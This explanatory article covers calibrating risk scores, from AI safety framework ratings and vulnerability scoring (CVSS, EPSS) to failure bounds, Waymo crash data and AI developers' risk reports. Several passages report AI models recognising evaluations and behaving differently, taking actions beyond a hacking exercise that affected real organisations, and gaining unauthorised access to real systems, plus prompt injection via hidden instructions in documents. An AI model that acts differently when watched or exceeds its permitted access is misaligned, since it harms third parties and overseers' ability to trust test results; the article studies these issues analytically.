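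Bello and Hastings propose replacing their assumptions with laboratory measurements. They would set up an imitation company with a store of documents, a language model and scripted employees, then record how much data leaked with different controls in place. This could measure how effective the controls are, but they would still need data from real workplaces on how often employees try to paste in confidential material, because in the laboratory the script sets that rate.

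### The case for scoring companies anyway

Stelling and colleagues argue that public scores are useful for comparing companies and pressing them to improve. They never present their percentages as the chance that an AI system is safe.

Comparing companies' scores can show that a measure is practical. Anthropic's framework scored 75% for having a senior executive responsible for risk, while the median company scored zero. The other companies would find it hard to argue that appointing one is impractical. Companies can also use the detailed marks to see what to fix. For each of the 780 marks, the researchers published quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, more than 100,000 words in all.

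Grading a framework's text also makes sense where the law relies on that text. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own safety framework, and developers that sign the European Union's code of practice must submit their frameworks to regulators. Regulators need to know exactly what a company has promised, and a sentence full of "may" and "as appropriate" gives them little to enforce. These rules also give companies a reason to write vaguely, since a firm promise is easier to break.

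It is less clear whether public scores put effective pressure on companies. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies respond to public ratings, especially when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the 2026 index, and the institute credited it with a more detailed framework. But companies were updating their frameworks as legal deadlines approached, so Meta might have improved without any index.

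Other changes were for the worse. The Future of Life Institute reported in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Meta had earned 90% for its pause policy a year earlier. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the retreat as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. Anthropic kept first place in the index despite its retreat, though the panel criticised it.

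We can't tell from this how much the scores matter, because nobody knows whether the companies would have abandoned more promises without them. The earlier scores do provide a dated record of what each company had promised, which makes it harder for a company to drop a promise unnoticed.

### No test against incidents yet

None of these four projects has compared its scores with later harm. Stelling and colleagues write that bringing the typical framework up to the best current practice could make AI substantially safer, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction", but they did not test that assumption.

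The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index has a new indicator that covers serious incidents involving each company's products and how the company responded. For example, reports that people had used xAI's Grok to make sexual images of minors contributed to xAI's F for current harms. Because these incidents count toward the grade, checking the grade against them would be circular. A fair test would leave that indicator out of the grade and count only incidents after 3 June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence.

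Even then, a simple count could mislead, because it would penalise companies that have many users, like the large web hosts described earlier, or that are open about their failures. Many organisations also lack the records. In earlier research by Dotan and others, only 2% of large companies reported keeping a log of AI incidents in 2022.

Researchers would also have to decide what to count. The index's grading sheets show that companies define the worst harms differently. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's definition covers malicious use that causes more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. A terrorist cyberattack on a power grid that killed 500 people would count under xAI's definition, but that death toll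 would fall short of OpenAI's. Under any of these definitions, such events should be so rare that comparing nine or twelve companies could take decades.

SaferAI scores the commitments companies make in their frameworks. Broken commitments are more common than catastrophes, so they would be easier to compare with the scores. Researchers could list the commitments in each framework, such as publishing test results with every new model, and check a year later which ones the company had kept. Ten commitments from each of twelve companies would give 120 outcomes. If companies with higher scores kept a larger share of their commitments, a customer would have some reason to trust a high-scoring framework. If they didn't, the customer would know to ask for evidence that a company had done what it wrote.

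## How a score is turned into a calibrated probability

Nobody has yet compared AI framework scores with later incidents, but researchers have made that comparison on a large scale for software vulnerabilities. Each published vulnerability has one score for how severe it is and another for how likely attackers are to use it.

### Severity from 0 to 10

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a vulnerability's technical severity from 0 to 10. An analyst answers set questions, such as whether an attacker needs an account and how much data the flaw exposes, and a formula turns the answers into a number. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or more are critical. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced* reports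 that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University argued that too many organisations rely on the basic CVSS score to determine the risk a vulnerability poses to them.

A CVSS score of 9.8 is a severity rating, not a 98% chance of an attack. When a vendor publishes no details about a flaw, the database's staff assume the worst and give it 10.0, so a high score may not mean that anyone knows the flaw is severe. People also apply the scale inconsistently. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), 68% of 59 CVSS users gave different severity ratings when they rated the same vulnerabilities a second time.

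### A forecast for the next 30 days

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will observe an attempt to exploit a vulnerability within the next 30 days. FIRST, an association of security teams, publishes EPSS and owns CVSS.

To build the third version, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, gathered 1,477 facts about each vulnerability, including its age, its vendor, words in its description, mentions on Twitter and whether anyone had published exploit code. These inputs also included the answers behind the CVSS score. For outcomes, they used records from security companies' sensors, which had detected exploitation attempts against 12,243 of the 192,035 published vulnerabilities over six and a half years.

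A machine learning program then calculated how much weight to give each input by building a series of decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of those before it. The researchers trained the final model on data up to October 2022. They then made forecasts from what was known on 1 December and compared the forecasts with the attempts that sensors recorded over the next 30 days.

EPSS version 4 came out in March 2025 and scored over 250,000 vulnerabilities. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) reports that adding records of malware and of attacks detected on individual computers brought the number of vulnerabilities with observed exploitation to about 12,000 a month. Version 5, which Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced for 15 June 2026, covers more than 318,000 vulnerabilities.

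### Five steps from score to probability

The same procedure works for any score, provided there are enough outcomes.

1. Define the event and the period. The first version of EPSS forecast exploitation within a year of a flaw's publication. Users plan their patching about a month ahead, so the second version switched to 30 days.
2. Record the outcome for every case, including those where nothing happened. The choice of records matters. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed 1,513 exploited vulnerabilities, while a private company, VulnCheck, listed 4,599. An analyst who used the first list would find exploitation about a third as common.
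3. Fit a mapping from scores to frequencies. The simplest is to group cases with similar scores and calculate how often the event happened in each group.
4. Test the mapping on later cases. FIRST's *The EPSS Model* describes training a model on 12 months of data that end two months ago, then testing it on the two months it has not seen.
5. Repeat as conditions change, because attackers and software change too.

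FIRST's figures for October 2023 are enough to carry out the third step for CVSS. They cover 139,473 vulnerabilities that had a CVSS score.

| Group | Vulnerabilities | Exploitation observed within 30 days | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7 or higher | 80,024 | 3,166 | 4.0% |
| CVSS below 7 | 59,449 | 686 | 1.2% |
| EPSS 10% or higher | 3,735 | 2,435 | 65.2% |
| EPSS below 10% | 135,738 | 1,417 | 1.0% |
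| All | 139,473 | 3,852 | 2.8% |

Vulnerabilities with a CVSS score of 7 or higher had a 4% chance of being exploited that month. Someone who read 7 out of 10 as a 70% chance would have overestimated it by a factor of nearly 18. CVSS does rank vulnerabilities to some extent, since attackers exploited the high-scoring ones more than three times as often as the low-scoring ones, but EPSS separates them far better.

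The difference matters to companies because most can fix only 10–15% of their open vulnerabilities in a month. Jacobs compared CVSS with version 4 of EPSS, with each set to catch about three-quarters of the vulnerabilities that attackers went on to use. A company following CVSS would have had to fix 50.7% of all vulnerabilities, while one following EPSS would have had to fix only 6%.

### Reading a calibration plot

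To draw a calibration plot, an analyst sorts forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plots one point for each bin. The point's horizontal position is the average forecast in the bin, and its vertical position is the share of cases in which the event happened. If the forecasts are well calibrated, the points lie near the diagonal. For example, if a bin holds 200 vulnerabilities with an average forecast of 30% and attackers use 60 of them, the point is on the diagonal. If attackers use only 20, the point is well below the diagonal, and the forecasts were too high.

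Jacobs and colleagues found that the points for the third version of EPSS lay very close to the diagonal. Empirical Security's *Probability and Prediction* points out that a single surprise can't show that such a model is wrong. In October 2023, 37% of the exploited vulnerabilities had an EPSS score below 10%. This doesn't mean the model failed, because a 1% chance for each of 135,738 vulnerabilities adds up to about 1,400 exploited ones.

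Wide bins can hide errors. Suppose a bin contains 100 forecasts of 20% and 100 forecasts of 40%, but the event happens in 40% of the first group and 20% of the second. The average forecast and the overall frequency are both 30%, so the bin's point lies on the diagonal even though both groups' forecasts were off by 20 percentage points.

### The Brier score

The Brier score measures calibration and discrimination together. For each case, we subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) from the forecast and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better.

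The first section described ten AI systems with coverage of 90% to 99%, of which the five with the lowest coverage leaked data. A reader who treats coverage as the chance of safety gives the system with 90% coverage a 10% chance of a leak. It leaked, so the squared error is (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81. The system with 99% coverage didn't leak, so its squared error is (0.01 − 0)² = 0.0001. The average over all ten is 0.424. Giving every system a 50% chance of a leak would average 0.25, which is better even though that forecast doesn't distinguish between the systems.

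*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) divides the score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty, here 0.25, is the score from forecasting the average leak rate for every system. Miscalibration is how much the score falls when we replace the forecasts with the best-fitting probabilities that keep their order. Here those are 100% for the five systems that leaked and 0% for the rest. They lower the score from 0.424 to 0, so miscalibration is 0.424. Discrimination, here 0.25, is how much lower these corrected forecasts score than the average forecast. The coverage scores therefore contained all the information needed to predict the leaks, but reading them as probabilities lost that information.

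Jacobs and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.0162 for EPSS and call it "objectively very low". The score is low mostly because exploitation is rare. Sensors recorded exploitation attempts against almost 8,000 of the 192,035 vulnerabilities that month, or about 4.2%, so giving every vulnerability a 4.2% chance would have scored about 0.040. EPSS's score is roughly 60% lower, and that reduction describes its performance better than the raw score does.

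### Calibrated but uninformative

A forecaster who forecasts the correct average for every case is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide what to fix first. Using the frequencies from October 2023 as forecasts for that same month shows this.

| Forecast for each vulnerability | Brier score | Improvement on the average |
|---|---|---|
| The overall average (2.8%) | 0.0269 | |
| 4.0% or 1.2%, depending on CVSS | 0.0267 | 0.7% |
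| 65.2% or 1.0%, depending on EPSS | 0.0161 | 40% |

All three forecasts are perfectly calibrated because they use the frequencies that actually occurred. The CVSS-based forecast is barely more informative than the average.

A change that improves calibration can make forecasts worse overall. In *Calibration in Context*, Resin (2026) examined image classifiers and warned against judging them by calibration error alone, because a lower error can come with a drastic decline in predictive performance.

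Empirical Security, which develops EPSS, reports that version 5 scored 0.633 on a measure of ranking, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. Random guessing would score about 0.025, and a perfect model would score 1. The company says it refined the calibration too, but its announcement includes no calibration measurements. Anyone using the percentages in a risk calculation would want to see a calibration plot for version 5.

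### What EPSS leaves out

EPSS forecasts whether sensors will record an attempt to exploit a vulnerability. An attempt counts even if it fails or the targeted computer doesn't have the flaw, but an attack that no sensor recognises doesn't count. CERT/CC (2022), a security group at Carnegie Mellon, criticised the second version because only about 10% of listed vulnerabilities had a detection rule that could register an attempt. It also noted low scores for flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting in internet-connected devices. The newer versions draw on more kinds of records, but a calibration plot can't show how much they still miss, because the forecasts and the outcomes come from the same sensors.

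Forecasts can also be accurate on average but too low for an easily identified group. EPSS does not use recent attacks on a vulnerability as an input to its daily scores. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that including them would reveal data that FIRST's partners sell and would lead the model to treat vulnerabilities with no observed attacks as safe. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025) argues that the scores are therefore too low for vulnerabilities that attackers have already used. FIRST tells users who have evidence of exploitation to rely on it over the EPSS score.

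Changes in attackers' behaviour, or in how well anyone observes it, can alter what a score means. Empirical Security's *EPSS* shows that the same cut-off selected a different number of vulnerabilities after version 4 added malware records. A company with a fixed rule, such as patching everything above 10%, could see its workload change suddenly. Jacobs and colleagues also considered whether attackers might switch to low-scoring vulnerabilities if defenders neglected them, but in 2023 they knew of no evidence that this was happening.

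For any one company, the largest gap in EPSS is that it contains no information about the company's defences. A score of 90% means that sensors somewhere in the world will probably record an attempt to exploit the vulnerability. If a laptop has 20 vulnerabilities with scores of 5% each, and they are independent, the chance of a recorded attempt somewhere against at least one of them is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. To turn that into the chance that someone will break into the laptop, its owner would also need to know how often attackers reach it and how often its controls stop them.

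*Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) proposes to fill part of this gap by asking experts how well a company's controls prevent exploitation. The method starts by treating every level of effectiveness from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then adjusts this using the experts' estimates. This is better than assuming the controls work, but the result depends on opinion. Even if an input is calibrated, the final figure may not be, so the company would still have to compare that figure with its own incidents.

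### Calibrating a coverage score

A regulator could apply the five steps to AI systems. In this invented example, on 1 January it records the coverage scores of 2,500 comparable systems, all marked against the same list of controls. At the end of the year, it finds out which of them leaked customers' data at least once.

| Coverage | Systems | Systems with a leak | Observed frequency | Isotonic estimate | Logistic estimate |
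|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–69% | 500 | 50 | 10% | 10% | 9.5% |
| 70–79% | 500 | 25 | 5% | 6% | 6.8% |
| 80–89% | 500 | 35 | 7% | 6% | 4.8% |
| 90–100% | 1,000 | 30 | 3% | 3% | 3.4% |

Of the 1,000 systems with at least 90% coverage, 30 had a leak, so the estimated chance of a leak is 3% a year. To allow for luck, we can add and subtract two standard errors. The standard error is √(0.03 × 0.97 / 1,000), or about 0.54 percentage points, which gives an interval of roughly 2% to 4%. If the insurer's claims assistant, with 92% coverage, resembled the other systems in its group, it would have about a 3% chance of a leak. Reading its coverage as a probability of safety would put that chance at 8%.

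Systems scoring in the 80s were observed to leak more often than systems scoring in the 70s. Isotonic regression assumes that risk never rises as coverage rises. Where the observed frequencies violate this assumption, it merges the neighbouring groups and gives them their shared average, which here is 60 leaks among 1,000 systems, or 6%. In Resin's study of image classifiers, isotonic regression produced better results overall than using each bin's own frequency.

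Logistic recalibration fits a smooth curve instead. If p is the chance of a leak and k is 0 for the lowest group, 1 for the next, and so on up to 3, the best fit is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −2.253 − 0.363k

Fitting the curve requires estimating only two numbers, so it needs less data than isotonic regression and is less likely to fit random noise. But the curve can be wrong if the real relation has a different shape. It implies about 24 leaks among the systems that scored in the 80s, but there were 35.

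Isotonic regression has the opposite weakness. For the ten systems in the Brier example, it gave probabilities of exactly 0% and 100%, which ten cases are too few to justify. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) warns that such a fit can look too good on the data used to make it. The regulator should therefore freeze both mappings now and see which has the lower Brier score on next year's leaks.

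That test would also show whether the relation between scores and leaks had changed. If 60 of the 1,000 best-covered systems leaked in the second year, the 3% estimate would be out of date. Attackers might have found a new method, or companies might have learned to tick more boxes because a high score now gave them a low risk estimate. The regulator would also have to redo the calibration if it changed the list of controls, since a system that scored 92% on the new list might be very different from one that scored 92% on the old list.

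The test would miss leaks that nobody noticed. If companies detect only half of their leaks, the true chance for the top group is about 6%, but next year's records will still appear to confirm the 3%.

### Splitting the systems by exposure

Suppose the regulator also knows who can use each of the 1,000 systems with at least 90% coverage.

| Who can use the system | Systems | Systems with a leak | Estimated chance in a year | Approximate 95% interval |
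|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees only | 800 | 8 | 1% | 0.5–2% |
| The public | 200 | 22 | 11% | 7–16% |
| **All** | **1,000** | **30** | **3%** | **2–4%** |

The claims assistant is open to customers, so its estimate rises from 3% to 11%. The 3% figure was correct for the group as a whole but far too low for this system. The interval around it was too narrow to show this, because it accounted for chance variation in the count but not for differences between the systems.

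The regulator might also want to split the systems by model, industry and the data they can reach. Each split makes the systems in each group more alike but leaves fewer leaks per group. With 50 equal groups of 20 systems, the average group would have 0.6 leaks, and a group with none could be safe or could have avoided leaks by chance. EPSS can use more than a thousand inputs because sensors record attacks on thousands of vulnerabilities every month. With 30 leaks in a year, the regulator would have enough data for only a few groups.

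## Estimating rare harms from AI systems

In the invented example, the regulator could draw on 30 leaks among its best-covered systems. A more severe harm may have no recorded cases, so a developer or buyer has to decide how reassuring the absence of incidents is.

### What a clean record can establish

Suppose testers run a system n times and it never fails. If the chance of failure on each run is p, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. We can then ask how high p could be before such a clean record had only a 5% chance of happening:

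(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this value of p the 95% upper bound.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the chance of failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

One year without a leak is only one trial for estimating how likely the insurer's claims assistant is to leak in a year. A year without incidents at all 20 of a vendor's customers is also weak evidence that incidents are rare. Even if each customer had a 14% chance of an incident every year, about 5% of such groups of customers would have a clean record for the year.

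The failure rate could be far below the bound, or even zero, so the bound is not an estimate of it. We also can't get the chance that the system will keep working from the bound alone, because that chance depends on what we believed before the tests. Someone who initially treated every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely would, after n clean runs, put the chance of m more at (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 300 clean runs, they would put the chance that the next 300 will all be clean at 301/601, or about 50%.

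A single failure raises the number of trials needed for a 1% bound from about 300 to about 470. If the developers then fix the fault, they have a new version, and strictly speaking the count starts again.

Engineers ran into this limit long before language models existed. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini argued that often no one can demonstrate the reliability society needs from its most critical software. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that some safety-critical systems had to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. Testing alone could establish that only with 3 billion failure-free hours, which would take one copy of the software about 340,000 years, or a thousand copies 340 years. Littlewood describes the levels of reliability that anyone can scientifically justify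 as "relatively modest" in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*.

Testers can learn more by concentrating on the dangerous situations. The insurer wants the annual chance of a leak to be below 1 in 1,000, and showing this by waiting would take 3,000 years without a leak. Suppose it knows that about 20 uploaded documents a year contain hidden instructions, and that leaks can happen in no other way. The controls then have to let through fewer than 1 in 20,000 of these documents. Testers could establish that by running 60,000 attacks on a copy of the assistant, if every attack failed, and software can generate and run that many. This method works only if the figure of 20 a year is right and the test attacks resemble the real ones.

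### Where tests differ from use

A bound from 300 trials applies to conditions like those in the trials. If the testers wrote 30 prompts and reworded each ten times, the results may be closer to 30 independent trials than to 300, and the bound for 30 trials is 9.5%.

Testing a random sample of ordinary conversations can easily miss failures caused by attackers. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, and half of all attacks succeed. A test of 300 random conversations has an 86% chance of showing no failures, but a service that handles 100,000 conversations a day will have about 50 failures daily. Attackers may also tell each other what works, in which case both the frequency of attacks and their success rate will rise after release.

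An update or a new kind of use can weaken controls after they have been tested. Engineers may have good reasons to think an update leaves most of the model's behaviour unchanged, but trials run before it can't confirm this.

Language models may recognise a test and behave differently in it, a problem that older software didn't have. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), that model more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic said this made its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release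 version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of 300 clean trials, always behaves safely when it does, and rarely suspects one in ordinary use. Only about 12 of the trials would then be evidence about ordinary use, and the upper bound on the rate of unsafe behavior there would be 22% instead of 1%. A model may also behave the same whether or not it suspects a test, in which case all 300 trials would count.

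Tests can also make a system look more dangerous than it is in use. AISI gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. That is 21% of runs, with a 95% interval of roughly 11–35% if the runs were independent. But AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model ran without the cyberattack safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. The 21% therefore measures the model's behaviour in one hacking exercise without those safeguards, and customers use Anthropic's models for many other tasks.

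### Driverless cars, where someone counts the miles

The driverless taxi company Waymo publishes data on its crashes and on the miles its cars have driven without a human driver, which totaled 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. It compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
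| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about 1,020 injury crashes over that distance, but they were in about 180. Chance can't explain a gap that large. The choice of benchmark matters more. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raised the human rate to allow for them. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%.

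Waymo did this analysis itself, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, reached a similar result. For *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS researchers took companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates, and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The two studies aren't fully independent, since both rely on crash reports that Waymo filed and mileage it supplied.

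The reduction in injury crashes in Waymo's data varies widely around the average. It ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, and it is 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections but 48% for rear-end collisions. A new city with a different mix of crashes could have a different result even if the software drove equally well there.

Some conditions are missing from the data. None of the cities gets much snow, and the comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo had driven too little for a statistical comparison. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones. The department called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then stopped using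 freeways in all five areas where it had allowed them, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Even if the 82% figure is correct for city streets, it doesn't measure a passenger's risk on a freeway.

Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, because even 271 million miles is too few to detect a difference from human drivers. If its cars had been in no fatal crashes over that distance, the upper bound on their fatal crash rate would still be about 1.1 per 100 million miles.

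The record also pools many versions of the software. To show with 95% confidence that a new version causes fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers do, Waymo would need about 14 million miles without such a crash, which is practical for a fleet that drives millions of miles a week. But Waymo's own record is about three such crashes in 271 million miles. To show that the new version is no worse than that, Waymo would need about 270 million more miles without one, roughly as far as the whole fleet has ever driven without a human driver.

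Before releasing a new version, Waymo uses a safety case and a set of tests to decide whether it is safe enough. It uses the crash data only afterward, to check whether that process worked.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. The freeway incidents seem to have been near misses, since Waymo said nobody crashed or was hurt, according to a November 2026 Fortune report. They still showed the regulator a hazard that didn't appear in the injury figures.

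Near misses are more common than accidents, so they provide evidence sooner. To estimate the probability of harm from them, the insurer also needs to know how often such errors end in harm. Suppose it finds 40 cases a year in which the assistant opened the wrong customer's file but didn't show it to anyone. If one such error in 20 normally leads to a leak, the insurer should expect about two leaks a year. If one in 2,000 does, it should expect one every 50 years. Until some leaks have happened, the insurer has little evidence about which rate is closer to the truth.

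AI companies can search for near misses and smaller incidents because they keep transcripts of what their models do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error gave them a real connection.

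Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access, and the fourth case turned up there in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as serious.

Three cases in 141,000 is one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mainly because the wider search included so many transcripts in which the same thing could hardly have happened. Neither rate is the chance that Claude will break into a real system when someone mistakenly connects it to the internet during a hacking exercise. Estimating that would require knowing how many exercises had an open connection and gave the model a reason to use it.

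The wider search may also have missed some cases. It found all four of the known ones, but with only four trials, the 95% upper bound on the share of cases it misses is 53%. Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage of the search had flagged, so the search could have entirely missed a type of misbehaviour that Claude tends to overlook.

### Experts and risk models

When there are too few incidents to estimate a probability from, analysts often ask experts for one. Experts' probabilities are harder to check for rare events than for common ones. For example, Barrett and colleagues asked their panel of AI models 100 forecasting questions, which were too few to test extreme probabilities.

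Analysts can learn more by asking about events that lead up to a rare harm, such as how many phishing e-mails the company will receive next quarter or what share of staff will click on one. These questions have answers within months. An expert who answers them well deserves some trust on similar questions, although predicting clicks differs from predicting a disaster.

A quantitative risk model combines such estimates. This invented example models attacks on small businesses by criminals who use an AI system. For each input, experts have given a middle value and a range they are 90% sure contains the true value.

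| Input | Middle value | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups that misuse the system | 100 | 25–400 |
| Attacks by each group in a year | 100 | 20–500 |
| Share of attacks that succeed | 2% | 0.5–8% |
| Share of successful attacks that would have failed without AI | 5% | 1–25% |

Multiplying the middle values gives ten extra successful attacks a year. To find the uncertainty, analysts usually have a computer draw a value for each input from its range, multiply the values, and repeat this thousands of times. Here a formula gives the same answer. Each range runs from the middle value divided by some factor to the middle value multiplied by it, and the factors are 4, 5, 4 and 5. If the inputs follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, and the experts' errors are unrelated, the factor for the result is

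exp(√((ln 4)² + (ln 5)² + (ln 4)² + (ln 5)²)) ≈ 20

The 90% range for extra successful attacks is therefore 0.5 to 200 a year. The average over all the possibilities is about 50, higher than the middle estimate of 10, because the high values are much further from the middle than the low ones. A report that gives only "ten attacks a year" would leave out both the range and the higher average.

Even this range may be too narrow. If the experts who underestimate one input tend to underestimate all of them, the errors won't cancel out. In the extreme case, the range would run from one attack in 40 years to 4,000 attacks a year.

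Even if laboratory tests established exactly what share of attacks succeed, the 90% range would shrink only to about 0.7–140, because the number of criminals and how often they attack would remain just as uncertain. Developers could narrow the range further by counting the accounts they close for misuse, though that count would miss the criminals they never notice.

The model is more useful for comparing safeguards. If a safeguard makes half of the criminal groups give up, it halves the number of extra attacks, whether the true number is 1 or 100. A developer can also use the model to choose which input to study next. Here, the two inputs with the widest ranges are how often each group attacks and how many of its successes depend on AI.

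### What a rating of "low" commits a developer to

AI developers usually describe the risk of catastrophe in words. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer didn't intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In November, Help Net Security reported that the company had rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low.

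The August report breaks this risk down into claims, which makes it much easier to criticise than a bare rating. It claims that severe misalignment that is pervasive and unknown to Anthropic is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Readers who put their own numbers on these phrases can reach very different results. Taking them to mean 5% and 60% puts the chance of unmitigated harm by this path at up to 2% (0.05 × 0.40), while taking them to mean 1% and 80% puts it at up to 0.2% (0.01 × 0.20).

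A year without a catastrophe can't show which of these readers is closer to the true risk, because both would expect such a year. Its probability is 98% if the annual chance of a catastrophe is 2%, and 99.8% if the annual chance is 0.2%.

Ratings can also be wrong because a safeguard wasn't working. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic retroactively worsened its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. A list of controls would presumably have shown the classifier as in place during those months.

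Outside reviewers provide some check on these ratings. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk from AI that automates AI research. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its rating of "very low", and noted that survey answers are hard to calibrate. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this risk.

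Both of those November conclusions can be right, because a threshold can give warning while the risk is still low. The threshold is easier to check than the risk, since it concerns how fast research is going now, not whether a catastrophe will happen. Five days after METR's review, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

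Other people can't easily repeat METR's checks. METR saw a great deal of private data, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that, to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. The assessment adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

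*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was a lighter review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Still, reviewers who see only a company's own report can judge whether its argument is coherent, but not whether the evidence behind it is complete.

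Developers could make their risk ratings easier to test by also giving probabilities for events more common than catastrophes. For example, Anthropic might estimate the probability that a search of next year's transcripts will find another case of unauthorised access to a real system. After several companies had made such forecasts for a few years, outsiders could start to see whose "low" ratings had been accurate.

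### Incident reports and their denominators

New laws in three US states should produce more incident records. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main requirements for developers of the most capable models.

| Law | In force | What it could add to the record |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Incident reports within 15 days, and protection for whistleblowers |
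| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, from developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Annual independent audits, starting in 2028 |

Mandatory reports are better evidence than voluntary ones because a company that leaves out its worst cases breaks the law. Whistleblowers can reveal incidents that a company hides. But an ordinary leak from the insurer's assistant would probably not be serious enough to require a report under these laws, so companies that merely use AI will still need their own records.

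The reports will provide the number of incidents, but as with the web hosts described earlier, calculating a rate also requires the amount of use. Even with both figures, a rate based on few incidents can mislead. Suppose one developer reports six incidents in 3 billion conversations and another reports two in 200 million. The second developer's observed rate is five times as high, but if both had the same true rate, the second would still have two or more of the eight incidents about 9% of the time.

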